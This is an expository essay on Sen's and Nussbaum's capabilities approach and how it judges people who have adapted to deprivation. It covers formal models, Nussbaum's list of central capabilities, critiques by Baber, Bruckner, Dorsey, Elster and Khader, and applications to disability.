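# Capabilities as a standard for judging people who have adapted to their circumstances

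## What is a capability, and how does it differ from satisfaction?

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people live, and what their society owes them, by what they are able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen set it out in lectures and papers from 1979 on, as an alternative to measuring welfare by income or happiness. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of basic justice on it. Both were responding partly to the fact that people who have very little often report that they are content.

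A woman who is poor, overworked and ill may be satisfied with her life because her religion and her neighbours have taught her to expect nothing else. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes someone very like her. Her capabilities are what she is able to do and be, including whether she can eat enough, see a doctor, read a newspaper and vote. Someone who knew only how satisfied she was could not tell whether she could read.

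### Satisfaction and preference

Economists have mostly measured wellbeing by "utility", and Sen distinguishes three meanings they have given the term: pleasure or happiness, the fulfilment of desires, and choice. On a satisfaction view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she feels happy or pleased with it. On a preference-satisfaction view, it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, however she feels about it afterwards. The choice version is a variant of this second view, in which economists infer what she wants from what she chooses. Sen thinks this variant is the weakest, because people don't always choose for their own benefit (they may choose for the sake of a football team or a great-aunt), and because we can't compare two people's wellbeing by observing their choices.

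Judging a life by satisfaction can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by preference-satisfaction. Suppose a man prefers bundle B of goods to bundle A in both years, but enjoys everything less next year. This year he has A, which gives him 8 units of happiness, while B would give him 10. Next year he has B, which gives him 6, while A would give him 4. (The numbers are invented, but the ordering is Sen's.) He is better off next year by his preferences, because he has the bundle he ranks higher, but his happiness has fallen from 8 to 6.

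Valuing something is not quite the same as wanting it or feeling happy. Sen does not find it puzzling that a person can learn to be happy without something and still value it.

### Functionings and capabilities

Sen's alternative starts from the life a person leads. A functioning is something she does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not she takes it. A formal freedom that she cannot use does not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there.

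Simply counting people's goods is not enough, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Sen compares two poor men. One has a higher income and eats more, but he also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is more undernourished than the other. Sen thinks it obvious that this man does not have the higher standard of living. In *Functionings and Capabilities*, Basu and López-Calva (2002) give the example of two people who each own a bicycle, one of whom may be unable to ride it as far because of a disability. Writers on the subject call such influences conversion factors. They can be personal, like metabolism or disability; social, like a law that bars women from voting; or environmental, like a cold climate that raises the amount of food a body needs.

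Custom also matters. Adam Smith noted that a respectable labourer in the Europe of his day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, whereas the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Appearing in public without shame was the same functioning in both societies, but it cost more in Smith's Europe. Sen concludes that a poverty line fixed in terms of capabilities can still rise in terms of income as a country grows richer.

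Sen's best-known example separates capability from functioning. Two people are starving to the same degree. One is very poor and has no food, and the other is fasting for religious reasons. Their functioning with respect to food is identical, but their capabilities are very different because the person who is fasting could eat. An observer who recorded only their nutrition would miss what makes the poor person's hunger an injustice.

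The options a person does not take may also matter to their standard of living. Sen supposes that he can choose among four ways of life, A to D, and chooses A, and that B, C and D then become unavailable. He says it is "not absurd" to see some loss in his standard of living, even though he would have chosen A anyway. But he grants that concentrating on actual functionings is to a great extent right for judging a standard of living. He also suggests that the loss can be described as a change in functionings, because choosing A when B is available is a different, "refined" functioning from doing A when there is no alternative.

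In *The Central Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum further divides capabilities into internal and combined ones. An internal capability is a trained or developed ability, such as being able to read or to reason about politics. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the outside conditions that allow its use. Her running example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose internal capabilities include her skill at sewing, the political skill she has learned, and a newly found self-confidence. A government may educate its citizens well enough to criticise it and then repress their speech, leaving them with the internal capability but not the combined one. Nussbaum also writes that some Indian states are open to anyone who wants to take part in politics but terrible at delivering the schooling and health care that would enable poor people to do so. In her terms,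 those people have neither the internal nor the combined capability, although the state is right to keep politics open to them.

### Sen's model

Sen expressed these ideas mathematically in his 1985 book, *Commodities and Capabilities*. Basu and López-Calva restate the model, which takes only a few steps, and so does Schokkaert in *The capabilities approach*.

Let x stand for the goods a person has. A function c turns goods into their characteristics: it turns a sack of rice, say, into so many calories and so much protein, and it is the same for everyone. A second function, f, turns characteristics into functionings. This one belongs to the person. It depends on her body and situation, and partly on how she decides to use what she has. The result is b, the list of everything she manages to do and be:

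b = f(c(x))

Happiness comes in only after this. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, write out the step: happiness u is a function of functionings, and the function (call it h) varies from person to person:

u = h(b)

Now let X be all the bundles of goods she could obtain, and F all the ways of using goods that are open to her. Her capability set, Q, is every combination of functionings she could reach by some choice from X and some choice from F:

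Q = all the b such that b = f(c(x)), for some f in F and some x in X

The definition of Q does not include the function h. Suppose that a woman can achieve only two combinations of nourishment and a say in village affairs, which an observer scores out of ten on each count as (3, 0) and (2, 1). She lives at (3, 0). In her first year there she rates her life at 4 out of 10. Five years later she has stopped hoping for more and rates it at 8. Her goods, her body and the village rules are the same, so Q still consists of (3, 0) and (2, 1). Only h has changed. A survey of life satisfaction would show her score doubling, while a survey of capabilities would show no change. Sen had this sort of case in mind when he described, in a passage that Schokkaert quotes, an ill-fed person who has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies".

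The example works because adaptation has changed only h. If the woman had also become too afraid to speak at a meeting, or had forgotten how to read, F would have lost some ways of using her goods, and Q would have shrunk as a result.

A person's capabilities can also grow while her happiness falls. Basu and López-Calva describe a version of the model by the economist Carmen Herrero in which utility depends on goods as well as functionings. In this version, a person can move to a bundle that widens her capability set but lowers her utility. Anand and colleagues give the simpler example of the right to vote, which adds to what people can do. By the capability standard, it may remain a good thing even if people would feel better with somebody else making the decisions. On a view that counts only wellbeing, a government should withhold the vote from such people.

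Two serious difficulties remain. The first is that nobody can, in practice, write down Q for a living person. Anand and colleagues, who surveyed about 1,000 adults in Britain in 2005, instead used indicators of it, such as whether people have the use of a car when they need one, or what prevents them from moving house. Most such data are people's own reports, and some of the questions ("How safe do you feel?") have no objective answer. So a person's adaptation can affect the measurement of her capabilities even though it isn't part of their definition.

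The other difficulty is one of principle. Q is a set, and to say that one set is better than another, somebody has to value what is in it. The comparison looks easy if one set contains everything in the other and more, but not if each contains something the other lacks. Judging a set by its best member alone would make the loss of every other option count for nothing. Schokkaert reports a proof by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu that three innocent-looking axioms about freedom imply ranking sets by their number of options, and Sen's objection that such a ranking ignores how good the options are. The model therefore includes a valuation function, v, which ranks combinations of functionings and is kept separate from happiness by Sen.

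Sen allows v to express either the person's own judgement of her living standard or the standards widely shared in her society, and he thinks the better choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. Either way, a change in values can change the verdict on Q even if Q stays the same. Defining the capability set without reference to contentment therefore doesn't prevent altered values from affecting the verdict.

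### Nussbaum's list and the threshold

Nussbaum settles the question of value in advance, at least for the part of life that she thinks a state must guarantee. She names ten central capabilities and holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires all of them. How she defends the choice of these ten is a separate matter. In short form they are:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
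2. Bodily health: being in good health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using a mind that education has cultivated, with freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger, without crippling fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good (a view of what makes a life worth living) and reflecting critically on one's plans.
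7. Affiliation: living with and for others, and having the standing of an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

The threshold is the level of a listed capability below which a person has a claim of justice. Nussbaum asks for an "ample" level of all ten, understood as combined capabilities, for every citizen. Those who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. A surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, so citizens whose constitution protects religious freedom have a claim against a government that violates it even if they are comfortable and well fed. If the contented woman of the opening example cannot read or see a doctor, she is below the threshold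 for at least two capabilities, even though she is satisfied.

The state owes her the opportunity. Nussbaum sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for health, because only the latter leaves people free to live unhealthily. She makes exceptions. States may compel children to attend school, since adult capabilities depend on it, and they may not offer anyone the option of being humiliated, even for a price. She adds that nearly everyone who uses the approach would prohibit slavery, even by voluntary contract.

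Sen has no such list and no threshold. For him, capability is what we should look at when we compare lives, and we can make many comparisons without a full account of what matters most. In his 1985 lectures he compared China with India. World Bank figures put life expectancy at 67 years in China and 55 in India, and literacy was above two-thirds in China and around one-third in India. China had also suffered a major famine in 1959–61 and gave its citizens less access to news. Sen reported these separately, with no overall score. The same outlook shaped the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income with life expectancy and education. *Sen on well-being* (2011) says his writings and advocacy had a crucial role in the index's design.

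Nussbaum's aims are narrower than Sen's because she asks only whether each citizen has the minimum, while he is willing to assess the overall quality of life in a society. But they are also more demanding, because she wants principles fit for a constitution and doubts that anyone can supply those without saying which capabilities count. Sen's reluctance to specify them seems reasonable to her when he is only making comparisons, but less clearly wise when he is writing about justice.

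AI systems may change what people value, and those people may approve of the change. Can we still judge the result by what they are able to do and be?

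## Why should a deprived person's contentment not settle what they are owed?

Sen and Nussbaum were writing about people whose values had changed under poverty and custom. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes talking with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger. They knew no other way to live, and did not think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they were much less content. They protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food, and washed more often. When someone asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

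If the women's contentment had settled what they were owed, the government would have owed them very little before the programme and a good deal after it, although they had needed clean water all along.

### The argument from adaptation

Sen's part of the argument is mostly an observation about how people cope. In his 1985 lectures, and again in *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argues that people who have lived with deprivation for years come to terms with it because they have to survive, and that they cut their desires down to what looks feasible. Nussbaum adds that habit, fear, low expectations and injustice affect what people choose and even what they wish for themselves. So a government can't get round the problem by asking people what they want instead of how they feel. Neither writer numbers the steps, but together they amount to something like this:

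1. People who live for a long time with severe deprivation often come to accept it, and some of them become content.
2. Acceptance can change how they feel and what they ask for without changing what they are able to do and be.
3. So a rule that decides what people are owed by their contentment, or by the preferences they happen to have, will give some people less because they have got used to having little.
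4. A rule of justice should not do that.
5. So a deprived person's contentment does not settle what she is owed.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims, and Sen and Nussbaum state them more strongly than the argument requires. If adaptation happens at all, even rarely, a rule based on contentment will sometimes give people less than they are owed because they have adapted. The argument's force comes mostly from step 4, which is a moral claim.

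Nussbaum defends that claim by showing what we would have to say without it. She argues against "subjective welfarism", the view that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes and that social choices should somehow add them up. Jayamma, one of her cases, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest because she did not think any of this could change. Vasanti, the woman from Gujarat, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women have to put up with. A subjective welfarist must say that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she accepts them, and that the village in Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water until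 somebody asked for it.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that poor or restricted circumstances have shaped, though Jon Elster and Serene Khader each add further conditions. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that her list of capabilities includes many things that women have not wanted. She thinks this is less paternalistic than it sounds, because the state owes people only the opportunity to have these things. But she concedes that the list relies on an ideal of critical reasoning that many people don't follow in their own lives.

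Martha Nussbaum rejects the view that people's wants are irrelevant, which she calls "platonism" while leaving open whether Plato held it. She objects that it disregards what people learn from experience. It matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. So contentment may count for something without settling what a person is owed.

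### Evidence, wellbeing and justice

These cases can suggest three conclusions at once, but each needs a different premise. The first is that contentment is poor evidence of how well a life is going, the second is that wellbeing does not consist in contentment, and the third is that claims of justice do not depend on contentment.

Contentment can be poor evidence of wellbeing only if the two can differ. If wellbeing were simply contentment, the women in Andhra Pradesh would have been doing well before the programme. So distrusting contentment as evidence usually requires a view of wellbeing that includes something else, such as health. But people may also report more contentment than they feel, in which case even someone who cares only about happiness should distrust the reports. Teschl and Comim (2005), in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, suggest that Daniel Kahneman's "objective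 happiness", which is built up from people's feelings moment by moment, may fit the capabilities approach better than ordinary measures of satisfaction. Anyone who concludes that contentment is poor evidence must also show that it misleads often, because an indicator that misleads us in one case out of a thousand is still a good one.

Facts about adaptation can't prove that wellbeing consists in something other than contentment. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, can accept every detail of Nussbaum's story. He will say that the women were better off for not being angry, and would have been better off still if they had been calm and healthy, since illness hurts and shortens lives. To answer him, we need the premise that one of two equally contented people can be better off because of what she is able to do and be. Many readers will accept this premise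 when they think about the village. But they will be recognizing what they already believe about wellbeing, and a hedonist who doesn't share that belief has no reason to change his mind.

A person can have a claim of justice without being badly off. If an employer underpays a rich man by £100 and he never notices, the employer still owes him £100. This argument depends on step 4, or on some broader principle about fairness or equal standing under which a claim does not lapse when the person stops minding. It does not depend on a theory of wellbeing or on how many people adapt.

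Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, similarly distinguishes, in discussing disability, between preferences that are a poor guide to what is good for a person and preferences that are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. Saying that a preference is a poor guide to her entitlements does not imply that she is irrational. Imagine a woman who uses a wheelchair and has lost interest in the town library because it has steps. She has filled her afternoons with things she likes better, and it might be silly to tell her that she is missing out, but the town should still build a ramp. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, keeps the distinction but holds that adaptive preferences of both kinds are nonautonomous, meaning roughly that the person is not governing herself in having them.

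The argument from adaptation therefore best supports the conclusion about justice. Nussbaum connects justice and wellbeing more closely. She thinks that if we can't use preferences to judge how people are doing, we can hardly base constitutional principles on them. She also finds it implausible to reject preferences as a basis for principles while keeping them as a measure of the quality of life. That seems too strong, because a government could publish life-satisfaction figures as a rough guide to how people are doing and still refuse to use them to decide who gets clean water.

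Even so, the argument establishes only that contentment does not cancel a claim. A further argument is needed to show what people have a claim to.

### Dividing a budget

In an invented example, Devi is undernourished and lives far from any clinic, while Arun is a retired official in good health who has had to give up his car. A local officer has 4,000 rupees to divide between them. She scores each of them out of ten for satisfaction and for one capability, bodily health, which has a threshold of 6. For simplicity, the example assumes that each 1,000 rupees raises the recipient's score by one point on whichever measure she is using.

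In year 1, Devi still minds her situation and rates her life at 3, while Arun rates his at 4. By year 6, Devi has stopped hoping for anything better and rates her life at 8, though nothing else has changed.

The officer might follow a satisfaction rule, giving money to the less satisfied person until the two are equally satisfied and then splitting the rest equally. Or she might follow a threshold rule, giving money to anyone whose health capability is below 6 until it reaches 6.

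| | Satisfaction | Health capability | Rupees under the satisfaction rule | Rupees under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devi, year 1 | 3 | 2 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Arun, year 1 | 4 | 8 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Devi, year 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Arun, year 6 | 4 | 8 | 4,000 | 0 |

In year 1, the satisfaction rule brings both Devi and Arun to 5.5. In year 6, it gives all the money to Arun, who rises from 4 to 8, level with Devi. Devi has lost 2,500 rupees because she got used to being hungry. The threshold rule gives her 4,000 rupees in both years, because her health capability stays at 2 and she needs four more points to reach the threshold.

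A utilitarian may object that he wants the greatest total satisfaction, whether or not it is equal. He would then give the money to whoever would gain the most satisfaction from it. Suppose that in year 6 each 1,000 rupees would add a full point to Arun's satisfaction but only half a point to Devi's, because she no longer hopes for much. Giving all the money to Arun would produce a total of 16, and giving it all to Devi would produce 14, so the utilitarian would give it to Arun. But if better food would please Devi more than a car would please Arun, he would give the money to her. A satisfaction rule therefore need not always neglect people who have adapted, but it makes their share depend on how they would feel.

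The threshold rule also has gaps. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, points out that Nussbaum's list sets a social minimum but doesn't settle what to do when there is too little for everyone to reach it, or when something is left over. If the officer had 5,000 rupees, the rule wouldn't settle how to use the last 1,000. If Devi had a neighbour who was also at 2, each would have a claim to 4,000 rupees, and the officer couldn't tell from the rule whether to bring one of them to 6 or both to 4. Baber also doubts that the items on the list are definite enough to use. Living in a rich country, she thinks of 85 years as a normal lifespan, but it is abnormally long by historical standards.

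These complaints are fair, and a capability theorist needs further principles to answer them. But they don't favour Baber's rival theory, since she grants that it does not allocate scarce resources either.

### Do deprived people prefer what they have?

Baber mainly objects that Nussbaum's cases don't show anyone preferring deprivation. Devi is satisfied with her life, but she would presumably take better food if somebody offered it. Her life could therefore count as bad if we judge it by her preferences, though not if we judge it by her feelings.

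Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose, so a person prefers x to y if she would choose x after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, whatever she feels at the moment. She can therefore prefer something she has never heard of. A student who takes Spanish, but would have taken Sanskrit if she had known about it, prefers Sanskrit. A person can also prefer something she has stopped craving. Baber, who is on a diet, has trained herself to walk past the bread and cheese in the supermarket, but she would gorge on both if they didn't make her gain weight. Someone who suppresses a desire benefits from losing the frustration, but she would be better off still with the thing itself.

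Baber then writes out how Nussbaum's subjects would rank their options. Vasanti's ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. a home and basic necessities, without beatings;
2. a home and basic necessities, with occasional beatings;
3. no home or basic necessities, and no beatings.

Vasanti stayed because she believed, with good reason, that only the last two options were available. When she left, her family took her back, contrary to custom, and she got what she had preferred all along. Jayamma would rather have had a better job, but she didn't expect to get one and saw no point in being upset as well as poor. The women in Andhra Pradesh learned from the government programme that they might be able to get clean water, which they already wanted.

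Baber contrasts deprived people with the bank employees whom a robber took hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the kidnappers, and she said years later that your values change in such a situation. Baber thinks her preferences really changed, and that such changes are rare among deprived people.

This is a good objection to how Nussbaum interprets her cases. Nussbaum wrote that Jayamma seemed to have no sense that she was being wronged. Baber calls this highly speculative, and resignation would explain Jayamma's silence just as well. The objection also shows that we can't infer from these cases that wellbeing is something other than the satisfaction of preferences, because a preference theorist can agree that all of these women were badly off.

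Baber is less convincing about women who say they approve of their situation. According to figures she cites, the share of women in Nigeria who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. She suggests that many respondents were reporting the local code of conduct and not their own view of it, and that education makes people aware of other codes. That may be right, but we would also expect such a fall if the women's values had changed.

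A capability theorist can accept most of this and still deny that preferences decide what people are owed. Baber says that preference rankings have no top, and that the bundle she would most like contains limitless wealth and complete idleness. Everyone would take something better than what they have. If an unsatisfied preference were enough for a claim of justice, Baber would have a claim to idleness just as Jayamma has a claim to fair wages. The threshold is meant to explain the difference by picking out some shortfalls as urgent. Baber appeals to fairness to explain why we should help poor women, but fairness is not part of her theory of preference.

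Baber also accepts that some women, even if they knew all about other ways of living, might prefer a code that subordinates them and permits beatings. Baber's theory implies that such a woman is better off living by that code. However rare such women are, the capability standard still gives them a claim to protection from assault and to a way to leave, whether or not they would use either.

### Can an adapted preference be a good one?

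A preference that has adapted to a person's circumstances may still be worth acting on. In 2009, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers dismiss as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. He proposed to tell the good ones from the bad by asking how the person herself judges them.

Suppose a violinist injures her hand at twenty, gives up her hopes of a concert career and comes to love teaching. Her love of teaching is a response to a loss of options, but it plainly still gives her a reason to teach. Teschl and Comim similarly find that adaptation can be positive as well as negative.

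Nussbaum can agree that the violinist's love of teaching is a reason for her to teach, but it would not have been a reason for a hospital to refuse to treat her hand. Likewise, Devi may have good reason to value the small pleasures that have made her life bearable, but the officer still has reason to pay for her food. The officer is offering her an opportunity, so she does not have to give up anything she has come to love.

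Bruckner's objection does succeed against the stronger claim that an adapted preference is no evidence of what is good for a person. Nussbaum sometimes sounds as if she believes this, as when she writes that her approach seems to entail that there is "something wrong" with a preference to put up with abuse. But she then explains that such a preference should not have the same role in social policy as a preference to defend one's bodily integrity. This claim about policy can be true even if some adapted preferences are good for the people who have them.

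Bruckner acknowledges that his test also has a difficulty. People can approve, on reflection, of preferences that are plainly irrational, and requiring them to reflect with full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Without a better account of reflection, a woman's approval of her situation may show only how thoroughly she has accepted it.

### Does it matter where a preference came from?

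In a 2017 article, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He took no stand on whether they are problematic.

Two women might both be unable to read and have no wish to learn. One was eager to learn as a girl but gave up when her father kept her at home. The other has never been interested, and would not have been even with a school next door. Only the first woman's preference is adaptive, yet it would be strange for the state to offer reading classes to her and not to the other. If both should have the chance to read, the reason can't be that one of them has adapted.

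The capability theorist should accept this. Both women are below the threshold, and Nussbaum's list supports a claim for each of them regardless of how they came to feel as they do. But the theorist then has to broaden step 4 of the argument from adaptation, which was that a rule of justice should not give people less because they have got used to having little. The broader claim is that such a rule should not give people less because having little bothers them less than it bothers others.

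The broader claim can't be true of everything. If there is one slice of cake and two well-fed children, it is reasonable to give it to the child who wants it more. Whether someone minds going without seems to be irrelevant only for certain important things, such as food when one is hungry, schooling, or safety from assault. So Dorsey's objection still stands, and it makes the argument depend more heavily on a list of what is important. Nussbaum can no longer show that society owes a woman something by pointing out that habit and fear have deformed her preferences.

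Adaptation still matters in practice. If it is common, the most deprived people will often be those whose contentment is least reliable as evidence, and a rule based on satisfaction will systematically misjudge what they are owed.

### Counting only informed preferences

Another way to defend preferences as a standard is to count only those that people would have if they were well informed. Utilitarians such as John Harsanyi and Richard Brandt proposed such corrections, and Baber thinks that any account of wellbeing as preference satisfaction must include one. This approach easily handles the case of the women in Andhra Pradesh, who did not know that they were malnourished. When they learned what was wrong and what could be done about it, they asked for clean water.

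Nussbaum replies that any such procedure we could accept would contain so many values that it would amount to a theory of what is good. Somebody could have told Vasanti the facts that her family would take her back and that other women live without being beaten. But according to Nussbaum, she also lacked the idea that she had rights and that her husband was violating them. If being "informed" includes accepting this idea, the theory gives the right answer only because the theorist has built the idea into it. Otherwise, a woman could know all the facts and still put up with the abuse, and the theory would have to count her preference.

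Baber partly answers this by treating ignorance of other moral codes as a kind of missing information. Someone can learn that other codes exist without being told which is correct. Many women in Vasanti's position would probably want to leave once they knew about other codes and had somewhere to go. For them, informed preferences and capabilities lead to the same verdict, and Nussbaum counts this sort of agreement as some support for her list.

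The argument from adaptation does not refute informed preference as a theory of wellbeing, because in each of Nussbaum's cases the woman would plausibly have chosen something better if she had known about it and been able to get it.

People's informed preferences are less suitable for deciding what they are owed. The officer with 4,000 rupees can't observe what Devi would want if she knew everything relevant. The officer would have to guess, probably from what well-informed people generally want, and would end up with something like a list anyway. It is easier to find out whether Devi has enough to eat and how far she lives from a clinic. And if Devi knew everything relevant and still preferred Arun to have the money, she could give it to him after she received it.

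## How can adaptation be told apart from an ordinary change of mind?

People give up old wishes all the time, and usually nobody sees anything wrong with it. A boy who wanted to be a train driver may become an accountant and be glad he did. Devi has also stopped hoping for something she once wanted. Anyone who says that her contentment comes from adaptation and the accountant's doesn't needs a way to tell the two apart.

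One way is to ask how the person came to have the preference, as the social theorist Jon Elster did in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. Another is to start by asking whether the preference is compatible with a decent life, as the philosopher Serene Khader did in a 2011 book.

### Two definitions and three cases

The title of Elster's *Sour Grapes* comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, tells himself that they are sour, and stops wanting them. As Ingrid Robeyns summarises his account in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, wanting something out of reach is painful, and a person can relieve the pain by coming to think less of it. If she does this without realising it, her preference is adaptive. Elster's definition doesn't depend on whether she is worse off without the thing.

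Khader thinks that a definition has to refer to flourishing. On hers, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing;
- it formed in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing;
- we do not think she would have formed it in good conditions.

She keeps the idea of flourishing basic and rather vague because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the best kind of life. She does not require the person to be unaware of what has happened.

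We can try both definitions on the fox, on the violinist who came to love teaching after she injured her hand, and on a woman we can call Meena, who grew up in a village where no woman could read and has never wanted to learn.

| | Elster | Khader |
|---|---|---|
| The fox | Adaptive | Not adaptive, if he has other food |
| The violinist | Not adaptive, if she changed her plans knowingly | Not adaptive |
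| Meena | Not adaptive | Adaptive |

The fox is Elster's model case, but Khader has no reason to worry about him because he loses very little by going without grapes. She would have reason to worry if the grapes were the only food for miles.

Elster's verdict on the violinist depends on details that an observer might never learn. If she saw what the injury meant and looked for other work she could enjoy, she made a sensible decision. If, a few weeks after the accident, she began to think that concert soloists are shallow and had no idea why, that opinion is a case of sour grapes. For Khader, it doesn't matter which happened, because someone who teaches music can flourish.

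Elster's definition does not cover Meena, because she never wanted to read and so had no painful wish to get rid of. Khader's definition does cover her if we think that illiteracy conflicts with basic flourishing and that Meena would have wanted to read had she grown up somewhere better. This difference matters because capability theorists care most about people like Meena. Watts (2009) draws a similar contrast in *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*. Elster was interested in sour grapes and the stories people tell themselves afterwards, whereas Sen and Nussbaum are more concerned with self-abnegation, in which people expect little for themselves.

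Writing about a project with young people who had turned down higher education, Watts recommends distinguishing between a person who has adapted her means of achieving wellbeing and one who has adapted her ends. A girl who picks an apprenticeship over a degree but still wants skilled and interesting work has changed only her means. If she has decided that interesting work is not for people like her, she has changed her ends. Many ordinary changes of mind affect only the means, and it would be silly to treat them as symptoms of deprivation.

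### How could anyone check?

The simplest check is to make the option available. If somebody lowers the branch and the fox eats the grapes, his low opinion of them depended on the fact that he couldn't reach them. The accountant, by contrast, would probably stay at his desk if a railway company offered him a job.

This check is less reliable for Meena. Suppose a school for adults opens in her village when she is forty, and she doesn't go. She may have been right all along about what she wanted, or she may be too tired after a day's work, afraid of looking foolish, or so used to managing without reading that she can't see the use of it. Because her absence could have any of these causes, we would learn less from it than from her attendance.

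Khader's last condition suggests another check. We can't observe how Meena would have turned out had she grown up near a school, but we can look at women who did and who otherwise resemble her. If nearly all of them learned to read and are glad of it, we have good evidence that she would have wanted to as well. The evidence is weaker if half of them never cared for it. A woman who would have had no interest in reading even with a school next door does not have an adaptive preference on Khader's definition.

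Comparisons of this kind can show whether bad conditions produced a preference, but deciding whether the preference conflicts with flourishing requires a judgment about what is good for people.

### The circularity worry

Nussbaum's view is closer to Khader's than to Elster's. She does not always object when people adjust their wishes to their circumstances. A child who would like to fly like a bird is better off giving up the idea, and she thinks we should encourage him to. She says we need "a substantive theory of justice and central goods" to distinguish this child from the women in her examples. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum’s Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never gives the principle that connects her examples, and tries to reconstruct it. On the broadest reading, preferences are adaptive if they fail to reflect the value of the things on her list.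 On a narrower one, the failure must also result from unjust deprivation.

We need the list of capabilities to diagnose adaptation, so we can't use that diagnosis to prove that the list is right. Suppose a defender of the list says that Meena ought to have the chance to read, and a critic objects that she is happy as she is. The defender answers that her happiness is only adaptation. If the critic asks how he knows, and the defender says that she lacks something on the list and doesn't mind, his argument is circular.

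The same reasoning could support an absurd list. Imagine a sect that believes marriage is part of basic flourishing. Its members meet a contented bachelor who grew up among godless people. By their standard, his preference for living alone conflicts with his flourishing and formed in bad conditions, and he would never have formed it in a devout village. When he tells them that he is happy, they say that he has adapted. They reason about him exactly as the capability theorist reasons about Meena. We can tell that they are wrong about him and the theorist is right about her only if we already know that reading matters in a way that marriage doesn't.

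Capability theorists can admit this without giving up their argument, because the argument from adaptation was only meant to show that being content does not cancel a person's claim. We can also see that a hungry person has little without accepting Nussbaum's whole list of capabilities.

If the women of a village read Nussbaum's list of capabilities and say that they see no point in taking part in politics, she can't dismiss their view by saying that they have adapted. Until she has an independent reason to think that political participation matters, their answer is evidence against including it on the list.

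One partial solution is to look at how the preference formed, as Elster does. If the women once wanted to speak at village meetings, and lost interest after men had shouted them down for years, we have some reason to distrust their indifference, whether or not politics is on anyone's list of capabilities. But this doesn't help with Meena, who never had such a wish.

The other is to ask people who have lived both ways. The women in Andhra Pradesh had experienced both water supplies and would not have gone back to the old one. Their own judgement is better evidence for the value of clean water than any diagnosis of their earlier contentment. But people can get used to new circumstances as well as old ones, so a preference for the life one has now is not decisive either. The evidence is strongest when people could easily return to the old way of living and choose not to.

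### Disability and wrongful diagnosis

Many disabled people say their lives go well, and some say they would not want a cure. Non-disabled people often explain this away as adaptation. In 2009, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected that we can't dismiss disabled people's reports of their wellbeing this way unless we have already assumed that being disabled is bad for them.

Her objection is convincing, and both definitions help to show why. A woman who was born deaf may be content to be deaf. She did not lose her hearing and then persuade herself that it mattered little, so Elster's definition does not apply. Khader's applies only if being deaf conflicts with basic flourishing, which is what the woman and her critics disagree about. Hearing people may feel sure that they would hate to be deaf, but most have never lived that way.

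It is also hard to know what she would prefer in good conditions. If "good conditions" include being able to hear, the critic has again assumed the answer. A fairer comparison would be with deaf people who learned to sign early, went to good schools and found decent jobs. If many of them are content to be deaf, we don't need deprivation to explain her contentment.

Khader knows that people can misapply her definition. According to Robeyns, Khader describes three "occupational hazards" for people who look for adaptive preferences, and each can arise with disability.

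Someone judging whether a person has adapted may mistake an external obstacle for a lack of desire. A man who uses a wheelchair and never applies for jobs in town may be as ambitious as his neighbours but unable to get there because the bus has no ramp. Baber made a similar complaint about Nussbaum's reading of Jayamma.

Observers may also misread a trade-off. Suppose a woman turns down an operation that would help her to walk because she would have to spend four months in a hospital far from her small children. She would still like to walk better, but an observer who recorded only her refusal might conclude that she had stopped caring about it.

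Observers may also fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to a culture or class they don't know. A hearing visitor to a deaf club, for example, may notice only that the members can't hear, and miss the jokes they are signing to each other.

Terlazzo points out that a theory which wrongly discounts someone's preferences as adaptive may also discount her capacity as a moral agent. Disabled people have particular reason to fear this, since others have often made decisions for them.

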